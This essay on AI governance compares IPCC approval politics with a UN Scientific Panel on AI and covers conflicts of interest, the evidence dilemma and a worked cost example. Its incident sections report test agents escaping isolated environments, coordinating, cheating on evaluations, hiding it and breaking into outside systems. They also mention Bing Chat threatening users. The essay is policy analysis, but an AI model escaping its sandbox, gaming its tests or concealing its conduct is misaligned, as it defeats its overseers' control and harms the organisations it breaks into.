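2. **Authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect, chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines, as Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes.
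3. **Drafts.** Outside experts review the first draft. Experts and governments then review the second, along with a draft of the summary. The authors have to answer every comment, and for the 2021 report on the physical science there were about 78,000.
4. **Final comments.** Governments send written comments on the last draft of the summary, and the authors revise it again.
5. **Approval.** Delegates and lead authors meet for a week or more. The chair puts the summary on a screen one sentence at a time and moves on when nobody objects. Small groups take the hard passages into side rooms.
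6. **Acceptance.** Governments accept the long report as a whole, without editing it. The authors adjust it where its wording no longer matches the approved summary.

The authors also have a veto in the approval session. Every sentence must agree with the long report, and they can refuse one that doesn't. This would make it hard for governments to insert a false statement, though they can still remove a true one fairly easily. If agreement fails, the rules let a government put a differing view on record. In practice, the session tends to run through the night until the objections stop or the sentence is removed.

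### What governments deleted in 2014

The best-documented deletions took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on ways to limit climate change. Figures in the draft grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Much of the recent growth came from upper-middle-income countries, above all China. The 1992 climate convention placed its main duties on a fixed list of richer countries, and governments were about to negotiate what became the Paris Agreement. The income groups could have become a new basis for assigning duties, and developing countries had the figures removed. Justin Gillis reported in the *New York Times* that rich countries also struck out language that might have implied large payments to poorer ones.

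The section on international cooperation lost the most text. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the underlying chapter, published a letter to the IPCC's leaders later that month. He wrote that governments had deleted almost 75% of the section, including nearly all the explanations and examples under its headings. In some cases one or two countries were enough to remove a sentence. Stavins did not accuse the delegates of bad faith; they were protecting their countries' positions in the climate negotiations, as their governments had sent them to do.

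The deleted figures stayed in the long report and its technical summary, where anyone could find them. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who helped write the report, doubted that the deletions were simply politics defeating science. In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), they pointed out that every way of grouping countries suggests something about who should act, so scientists who choose one are already taking part in the negotiation.

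Berlin was not typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. Summaries shrank where the politics were most sensitive and governments could not agree. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, most changes came before the approval session, as its authors responded to written comments. Several of the researchers had helped run an IPCC working group, so they had some stake in the result, but others can check it by repeating the count.

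The evidence on clarity is mixed. *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage* (Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues, 2016) found the summaries hard to read, with little improvement over the years. Mach and colleagues found them about as readable as other professionally edited assessment summaries, but those may be hard to read too. Neither measure captures what worried Stavins. A summary can lose the one figure a negotiator needed and still grow longer because examples were added.

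### The case for approval

The argument for letting governments approve the text is that approval makes it harder for them to dispute the text later. Delegates see every sentence and can block any of them, so each sentence that remains has the consent of every government in the room. A government that later denies one contradicts itself in public, and its opponents can say so, which most governments would rather avoid. If these premises hold, negotiators can treat the summary as settled and argue only about what to do.

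Governments sometimes reuse figures from a scientific summary they have already approved. The IPCC summary that governments approved in March 2023 said greenhouse gas emissions would need to fall 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019, to keep warming near 1.5°C. In December of that year, nearly 200 governments, including the large oil producers, put the same figures into the decision of the UN climate conference in Dubai. They fought hard over fossil fuels at that conference but did not have to argue about these figures.

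One objection to government approval is that governments dilute the findings to reach agreement. The record suggests that they do this mainly when a finding bears on who should act and who should pay, and those are unfortunately the findings negotiators need most. The same would probably happen with AI. Delegates could easily approve a paragraph on how models learn, but they would argue for much longer over the finding on how much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, or over any sentence that connects a particular country's companies with weak safeguards.

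The other objection is that consent binds a government much less than the argument assumes. When the IPCC accepted the 1.5°C report, the US State Department said that this did not imply American endorsement of the findings. Two months later the United States and three other countries refused to "welcome" the report. Consent binds even less after a change of president. American delegates approved the IPCC's summaries from 2021 to 2023, but in July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers, chosen by the energy secretary, that disputed much of the mainstream science. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

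Any member of the UN can take part in the IPCC, so the order works by withholding American delegates and money. A later president could reverse it by sending a delegation. American scientists can still serve as authors, because organisations other than governments may nominate them.

The argument that approval binds governments rests on a weak premise, that governments want to avoid contradicting themselves. A government whose supporters applaud the contradiction does not mind contradicting itself, so its earlier approval will not restrain it. But the approved text is still useful to the governments that stayed. A government that leaves also gives up its power to have sentences deleted, since only delegates in the room can object to them.

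### Control of the calendar and the money

IPCC member governments can also delay a report before there is any text to approve. They set its timetable and budget by consensus, and for nearly three years they have failed to agree on when the next set of reports should appear.

The dispute is about the global stocktake, the review of progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The technical phase of the next one ends in June 2028. Some governments, notably small island states, want the IPCC to finish all three main reports in 2028 so that the stocktake can use them. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia at earlier sessions, want to spread the reports over 2028 and 2029. They argue that the authors, whom the IPCC selected only in August 2025, need more time, and that scientists should not have to fit a political calendar.

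In October 2026, IPCC delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed seven proposed timetables to four, listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). The fastest would deliver the three reports in May, July and September 2028, and the slowest would deliver the last in July 2029. Even the fastest would deliver only the physical science report before the technical phase ends, although all three would be ready before the political conclusion at the end of that year. The delegates could not choose, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, warned that countries might have to decide their next steps without an agreed view on questions such as whether some warming is reversible.

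Both sides can cite Cash and colleagues. A report loses salience if it misses the stocktake, but it loses legitimacy, and perhaps credibility, if authors and reviewers in poorer countries had no time to work on it properly. Some governments that ask for more time would also benefit from a stocktake with less science in it, and nobody outside their delegations can say how much of their argument is sincere.

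The deadlock nearly stopped the work, because the October session also ended without a budget for 2027. Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a budget but put off the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the budget is only partial.

The UN Panel on AI does not have this particular problem. Its founding resolution sets a yearly deadline, and the General Assembly can decide by majority vote, as it did when it appointed the Panel's members over an American objection. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, one such objection could have delayed the appointments for years.

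### How the UN Panel came to have no government approval

The International AI Safety Report never had an approval session, and its writers and chair decide the final text. Governments had to negotiate who would control the UN Panel's text, and they disagreed.

In March 2025, an early UN draft proposed a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly but serving in a personal capacity. The bloc of developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating the experts and a way for governments to guide the Panel's administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. This account is from Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. He was the bloc's negotiator, so he knows the talks well but was not neutral.

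The governments with the least AI wanted more control over the science. Most leading AI researchers work in a few rich countries, and a government channel would have given other countries a way to take part without having a famous laboratory. Richer countries risked little by trusting the scientists, since many of them were their own. Independence and fairness were both reasonable aims, and each side favored the one that served its interests.

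Governments agreed that big technology companies should not influence the Panel. They also wanted to limit the UN's role to logistics, because UN agencies compete for AI mandates and donors' money. They could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left these open. The IPCC's member governments, by contrast, set its rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making themselves.

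*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written by researchers at Oxford, had suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 member states would approve the annual report. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the wording would require two thirds of the council, or 27 votes. This would have prevented one or two countries from removing a sentence, as they could in Berlin. It would also have made a dissenting government identify itself instead of just getting the sentence removed.

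However, the Oxford plan would have let 27 governments overrule the experts on a point of fact, and a large majority of states might well agree on something convenient but wrong. The IPCC's process avoids this weakness because its authors can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence.

The final resolution has neither the state council nor the separate advisory committee. The Panel's members alone decide what goes into the report. Governments kept some indirect influence, because the General Assembly appoints the members and can give the co-chairs its views in a discussion up to twice a year. Bengio and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the first report was published, so it was not a complete surprise to governments. According to Bengio, member states asked many questions at that meeting about the concentration of AI in a few countries. Governments could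 ask the Panel to look into the issue, but they could not make it change the text.

### Members' interests and donors' money

Even with governments kept away from the text, the Panel has ties to the AI industry. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The limit of two members per nationality does not prevent this. Both American members are university professors, so the four company employees count towards other countries. There is a decent argument for including them, because people who build the most advanced models know things that outsiders don't, but they are also assessing an industry that pays them.

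The UN General Assembly's resolution addresses conflicts of interest through disclosure. Candidates had to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it did not say who should judge them or when a member should withdraw from a discussion.

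A week after the Panel's first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the Panel for this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They noted that the report contains no declarations of members' interests. It names the Panel's four donors but does not give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. They said explicitly that these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but complained that readers have to take its independence on trust. They also found it awkward that a body which warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

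Some other scientific bodies disclose more. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them, so the Umeå researchers want the Panel to publish more than the IPCC does. The IPCC is not an ideal model here, since it adopted its conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, after an outside review recommended one.

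The Panel's funding is harder to fix than the declarations. Its secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its work without its donors, which is presumably true because the resolution provided no new budget. Voluntary funding is not unusual, and the IPCC also depends on it. But the Panel has only four donors, so losing one would noticeably affect its budget. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling the contributions so that no donor funds a particular piece of work.

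They would also separate the Panel from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat and has its own policy aims. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give that office the job. The Panel has a partial safeguard against the office's influence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that the staff who help with drafting and editing answer to the Panel on substance and to the United Nations University, a separate body, on administration.

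In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. These ties do not show that anybody changed a finding, but the Panel would have been better off publishing the details itself in July. Opponents of an assessment look for this sort of material, as IPCC authors learned when industry groups attacked them personally.

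### Disagreement inside the Panel

Experts can dilute a text even without government involvement. At the launch of the first report, Ressa called it the floor of the Panel's concern, not the ceiling. According to the United Nations transcript, she said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This makes the remaining findings more credible, but a danger that 30 members took seriously and ten doubted may appear in a weaker form or not at all, and readers can't tell when this has happened.

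Tucker and colleagues also object that the first report presents only a broad consensus, although the Panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. They want the Panel to publish its method for settling disputes, set out competing views where members differ, and state its confidence in each finding.

The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. The report lists subjects on which the Panel could not reach confident conclusions, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, and mentions that forecasts on that question diverge widely. But it gives little indication of how sure the members are about the findings they present.

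The IPCC shows how a panel might report uncertainty and disagreement. Its reports use fixed terms for probability, such as "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%, and separately rate confidence by the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Bommasani also notes that IPCC authors can describe alternative interpretations where no consensus exists. A government deciding whether to let autonomous agents run a power grid would want to know whether all 40 panel members consider current control methods unreliable or whether they were closely divided. Three months was not much time to set up such a system, and the next annual report should show whether lack of time explains its absence.

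### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked about the rule against recommendations. One asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, given that the American government had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then allowed them back.

Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, gives the same reason. Scientists can establish whether a safeguard fails, but how much risk to accept depends on what people want. Bengio thinks that mixing facts with preferences distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy separate. Ressa gave a more practical reason, which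 was that a report without recommendations can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

A reporter from Agence France-Presse objected that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that the UN had created the Global Dialogue to discuss policy, and that scientists, including himself and Ressa, remain free to argue for policies outside the Panel. Ressa said that policy prescriptions would come in Geneva the following week, but they did not. Separating the scientific work from the policy work makes sense in principle, but so far only the scientists have done their part.

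Facts and preferences are also hard to separate in practice. When another journalist asked about urgency, Ressa mentioned independent assessment of models, national safety institutes and incident reporting, and said the Panel wanted transparency. A minister listening would have had a fair idea of what she recommended. This is probably unavoidable, because if a panel reports that outsiders test medicines and aircraft but not AI models, most readers will conclude that outsiders should test AI models too.

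Avoiding recommendations has not made the Panel acceptable to the US government either. In February 2026, before the Panel had written anything, an American diplomat said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, as the Inquirer reported. Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates. Avoiding recommendations does not address either objection, but the UN could at least answer the complaint about transparency by publishing how it chose 40 members from 2,600 applicants.

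## Deciding before the evidence is complete

A government can accept everything in an assessment and still not know whether to act. The UN Panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control over AI agents, and it found no reliable estimate for the worst outcomes. Officials deciding this year whether such agents may run part of a power grid have to do so without these figures.

Both AI bodies call this problem the evidence dilemma. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues explain that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may adopt useless or harmful rules and then find them hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The report does not say which mistake is worse, since that would come close to recommending a policy.

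The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applied the dilemma to loss of control. Experts disagree more about the probability of this risk than about that of most others. Preparing for it would take a lot of advance work on safety techniques and on governments' ability to test models. If AI improves extremely fast and models often hide their real goals, a government that waits until the danger is clear may not have time for that work. But preparation has drawbacks too, and the danger may never materialise.

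The UN Panel took a similar position when it published a brief on AI agents in September 2026. In the press release for that brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the Panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable. It is easy to mistake uncertainty for such evidence, because "nobody has shown that this is dangerous" sounds a lot like "this is safe".

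The dilemma is harder for risks with weaker evidence. Researchers have good evidence on scams that use AI-generated media and on AI's ability to find software flaws, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities, they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues deliberately concentrate on the uncertain risks, so their report mostly covers the cases governments will find hardest to decide.

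### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose a government is considering strict testing rules for AI agents and does not know whether the agents will cause serious harm in the next few years. The rules cost $2 billion whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, the rules limit the loss to $5 billion. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real, but $22 billion if it is, because the damage has grown and officials have to write rules in a hurry.

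| | Danger not real | Danger real |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Wait | 0 | 22 |

If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, acting now costs 2 + 5*p* on average and waiting costs 22*p*. Acting is therefore cheaper when *p* is above 2/17, or about 12%. So a government can be right to act against a danger it thinks probably doesn't exist. If the probability is 15%, acting is still cheaper, but the rules will turn out to have been unnecessary about six times out of seven. Politicians who adopt them will usually look foolish afterwards, which may be one reason politicians prefer to wait.

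The threshold depends on the costs. If late action costs 32 instead of 22, perhaps because AI spreads faster than expected, the threshold falls to 2/27, or about 7%. If late action still costs 22 but early rules cost 6, because they are hard to repeal and keep costing money for years after people stop thinking they are useful, the threshold rises to 6/17, or about 35%. Two people may therefore agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about what to do, because one is more concerned about how fast AI spreads and the other about how long laws last.

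The threshold is even more sensitive to whether the rules work. If early rules cost 2 but only reduce the loss from 22 to 18, acting now is better only when *p* is above 50%. This is a difficulty for AI, since the UN Panel found that hardly anyone measures whether existing instruments for governing it work.

The example also assumes that a government that waits will find out whether the danger is real, and will adopt rules only if it is. With AI, it might wait and still not know, particularly if models behave better in tests than in use. It would then have to adopt rules without knowing whether it needed them, which it could have done earlier at lower cost, or do nothing and risk a loss that may exceed 22. Either way, waiting is worse than the table shows, and the threshold is below 12%.

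Average costs are also a poor guide to losses from which a country could not recover. A government facing such a loss would want to act at a lower probability than average costs would justify.

### How much evidence a rule should need

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's first AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress from California had opposed the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements and argues against them.

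People who want strong evidence first have different reasons. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to establish AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems, before making new rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. If they are right, a government has no value of *p* to compare with the threshold.

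In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily. This fits the worked example, because a mistaken rule does more harm when it is hard to undo.

Laws can preserve a mistake. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Yet according to Bengio and colleagues, recent improvements have increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from the computing power a model uses while answering. A threshold based on training does not count the computing power used later, so it may miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. The legislators foresaw this problem and told a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, but legislators must still pass those changes.

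In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind accept that early measures rest on thin evidence and are therefore more likely to backfire, but they reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. They propose preparing now for dangers that could follow from foreseeable improvements, and postponing work on dangers that would need capabilities not yet foreseeable, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability arises. This is a sensible way to sort risks. But it depends on safety research advancing quickly enough for developers to see the later dangers coming, and the UN Panel's main finding in July 2026 was that safeguards are falling behind.

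Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from collecting that evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn much from the incident. A government that insists on evidence before requiring disclosure may wait indefinitely, because the company that holds the evidence has no duty to share it.

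They also argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. For example, researchers can easily detect openly prejudiced statements by a model and train it to stop making them, but subtler prejudice often remains. Past success can also lead people to discount warnings, as engineers did after the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights and before it broke apart on the tenth. Industries such as tobacco have asked for more evidence just to gain time, though that doesn't show that everyone who asks for it is doing the same.

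Casper and colleagues conclude that AI rules should aim first to produce evidence. They list 15 ways for governments to do this and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States all have substantial room for improvement. Their argument is strong for rules about disclosure and study but much weaker for bans, because a lack of evidence does not show that a danger exists, and if disclosure rules reveal no danger, that should count somewhat against further restrictions.

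They are harsher about the article by the seventeen researchers. They think its milestones, such as a classification of risks, are too vague for anyone to judge when the evidence is good enough. They also found that five of the researchers had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong.

The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani helped lead the 2025 California report, which favoured rules that produce evidence. He, Casper and Kapoor then joined the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. They could presumably agree more easily on how to describe the dilemma than on how to resolve it.

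The worked example shows why disclosure rules appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Suppose such a rule costs 0.5 and reveals a real danger early enough to reduce the loss from 22 to 12. The rule is then better than waiting when *p* is above 5% and better than the full testing rules when *p* is below about 21%. People whose estimates of *p* fall between those values should support it. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures that produce evidence faster, including safety evaluations, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

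### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

According to Rudaw, the UN Panel warned on 1 July 2026 that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. Agents at OpenAI had been violating instructions since May. The company was training and testing them on computer security tasks, in environments meant to isolate them from the outside world and from one another. With no human directing the individual steps, some got out, coordinated their activity, cheated on their evaluation and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

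OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in later in July. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period investigators examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

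The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released an unedited version of its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and makes no recommendations. According to the brief, no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for reporting them across borders.

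Bengio summarised the main finding in the press release. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to do so. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

Whether the OpenAI incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The Panel uses the term when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In February, Bengio and colleagues used a stricter definition, which requires that the system be outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The incident could be stopped, so it does not meet the stricter definition, but it fits the Panel's fairly well, at least for the weeks it lasted. An apparent jump in danger between the two assessments may therefore reflect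 the change in definition.

### Whether an incident moves governments more than a report

Governments had heard warnings about AI well before the incident. The UN Security Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Bengio was due to brief another meeting in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). So AI would probably have come up at the Council in 2026 even without the incident.

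The incident seems to have changed the subject of the discussion. The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

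Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). No government at the meeting made this principle a rule. It would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence of safety before a company built a system. The opponents of California's 2024 bill had wanted evidence of harm before the state restricted a company.

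The governments mostly restated positions they already held. According to 谭, France's foreign minister wanted common rules within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary wanted companies to be more transparent. The Russian delegate said that each state should decide on its own controls. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned against any drift towards global governance. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that an American official had rejected global governance in similar terms in June, before OpenAI had disclosed anything. Two days after the Council met, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

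Yet Trump signed the White House accord with AI companies only four days after that article. The incidents apparently led his administration to seek voluntary promises at home without changing its view of international rules.

The European Commission had more power to respond. On 7 September, its spokesperson said it was looking into an incident in May in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he added that this was not the first time people had lost control of AI agents. The Panel's brief came out two weeks later, so it cannot have prompted the inquiry. The Panel's July report may have helped officials see the incident as a loss of control rather than an ordinary hack, but companies and journalists were using the same language.

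In October the Commission sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission's first requests to developers covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use the models. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

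But the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes, and some lawyers doubt that it does. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

Both sides of the dispute about evidence can cite this case. The EU wrote its exemption before anyone had seen test agents break into another company, and may have written into law the mistaken assumption that models are harmless until they are released. But if the Commission had waited for such an incident before seeking any powers, it would have had none to use in October and would only have been starting work on a bill.

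The sequence suggests that incidents move governments more than reports do. The Panel's July warning led to a presentation in Geneva, while the break-ins led to an inquiry, formal questions and possibly fines. The Commission's new enforcement powers, which began on 2 August, also made these responses possible. The ozone hole had a similar effect on an earlier negotiation.

Reacting to an incident can be rational. Suppose a government thought there was a 5% chance that AI agents posed a serious danger, and that an incident like OpenAI's was three times as likely if they did as if they didn't. The incident should raise its estimate to about 14%, which is above the 12% threshold in the worked example. A small accident can therefore justify a large policy change even if it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

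Relying on a small first accident as a warning worked tolerably well with Hugging Face, but it would not work with a biological weapon, because a report may be the only warning that comes in time.

The American government acted against Anthropic's models in June before any accident had happened, but it had few measures to choose from. It took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The action was easier to reverse than a law would have been, but it hurt anyone who depended on the models. Governments with narrower measures available could act on weaker evidence, because a mistake would do less harm.

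### What caused the incident, and which remedy follows

The Panel gives two explanations for the OpenAI incident. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The one it considers more serious is that training may give agents goals of their own and lead them to knowingly break safety rules and cover up what they did. If so, better security might stop today's agents but not future ones that understand the safeguards and plan around them.

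In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply that the brief treats a company's conduct as a technical failure of its model. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the limits weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They ask who built the system and what incentive that company had to secure it properly.

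They also object to the language. The Panel states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds, but elsewhere in the brief it describes agents as willingly taking a risk to benefit their group. Tucker and colleagues argue that the agents' written messages show only what text was plausible given their training and inputs, and are not evidence of intentions. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio spoke of actions that would be crimes if a human had committed them. A listener might reasonably ask which humans were responsible, and the critics want governments to pursue that question.

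Eryk Salvaggio had made a related criticism in July in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), which compares official definitions of AI over seven years. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as designed to operate with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea of design in 2024. The UN Panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this omission into policy.

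That fear seems somewhat exaggerated. The AI Act's definition does not mention human-defined objectives either, yet other parts of the Act place detailed duties on the companies that provide AI. Salvaggio also quotes the Panel's own statement that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. But a minister's staff may well copy a definition from the report without reading that statement on page 38.

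Tucker and colleagues partly argue against a position the Panel does not hold. The Panel said that OpenAI's agents escaped partly because people neglected basic security, and it attributes the agents' goals to training, which companies choose. An agent that does what its training led it to do can still be misaligned if its developers did not want the result. Their criticism of the Panel's emphasis is stronger, because most of the brief is about the agents and the technical controls around them.

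The emphasis matters because a government will usually look for a remedy that fits the cause it has been given.

| Stated cause | Remedy it favours | What a government needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The company neglected basic security | Security standards and inspections for test environments | Which precautions were missing |
| Training gives agents unintended goals | Safety research, outside evaluation, or licences for frontier models | How more capable agents are likely to behave |
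| The company could impose risks on others without paying for them | Liability and fines | Who suffered a loss, and whether the company took reasonable care |

The stated cause also affects how much a government should learn from the incident. If carelessness fully explains the break-in, it would have been about as likely whether or not future agents are controllable. The break-in is then evidence mainly about OpenAI, and the estimate in the earlier example should stay near 5%. If training is also a cause, the incident is a warning about every company that trains agents in a similar way.

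Tucker and colleagues prefer liability partly because it avoids the argument about probability. A court can order a company to pay for a break-in without deciding whether AI might one day escape human control. The Panel doubts that courts can easily settle what caused the harm or what counts as reasonable care, and notes that some losses would be too large for one company to pay. Liability is therefore most useful for harms like the one Hugging Face suffered. Governments need to prevent catastrophes that would bankrupt the company responsible, and to do that they have to judge the risk in advance.

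At the Security Council, Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The Panel could not have drawn that policy conclusion under its own rules. Licensing makes most sense if training itself can produce dangerous agents, because a regulator can refuse permission before the harm occurs. If the problem was simply poor security, licensing would be an expensive way to get companies to secure their test environments.

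The Commission has so far avoided choosing one cause. Its October questions covered the security of test environments and outside evaluation, which could reveal dangerous behaviour whatever its cause. If the Commission opens a case over risk assessment, it will have to be more specific, because it would need to show what OpenAI and Anthropic should have foreseen.

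## What acting costs each country: the ozone and climate cases

Two governments can agree about a danger and its cause and still respond differently, because acting would cost one of them far more. The ozone layer and the climate are the best cases for studying this. Scientists organised large international assessments of both, and mostly the same governments received them, but they responded strongly on ozone and weakly on climate.

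### Exposure, cost and four kinds of country

In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) argue, as they first did in 1994, that a government's position in environmental negotiations depends mainly on how badly the problem would hurt the country and how much reducing it would cost the country. For AI, the corresponding factors are exposure to harm and the cost of restraint, meaning what a country gives up by limiting an activity that an assessment finds risky.

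| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of restraint | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost of restraint | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict international rules because they have a lot to lose and can act cheaply. Draggers resist such rules. Intermediates want protection but find it expensive, and bystanders could act cheaply but see little reason to.

A country can change type if new technology makes restraint cheaper or if officials learn that the harm is worse than they thought. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered.

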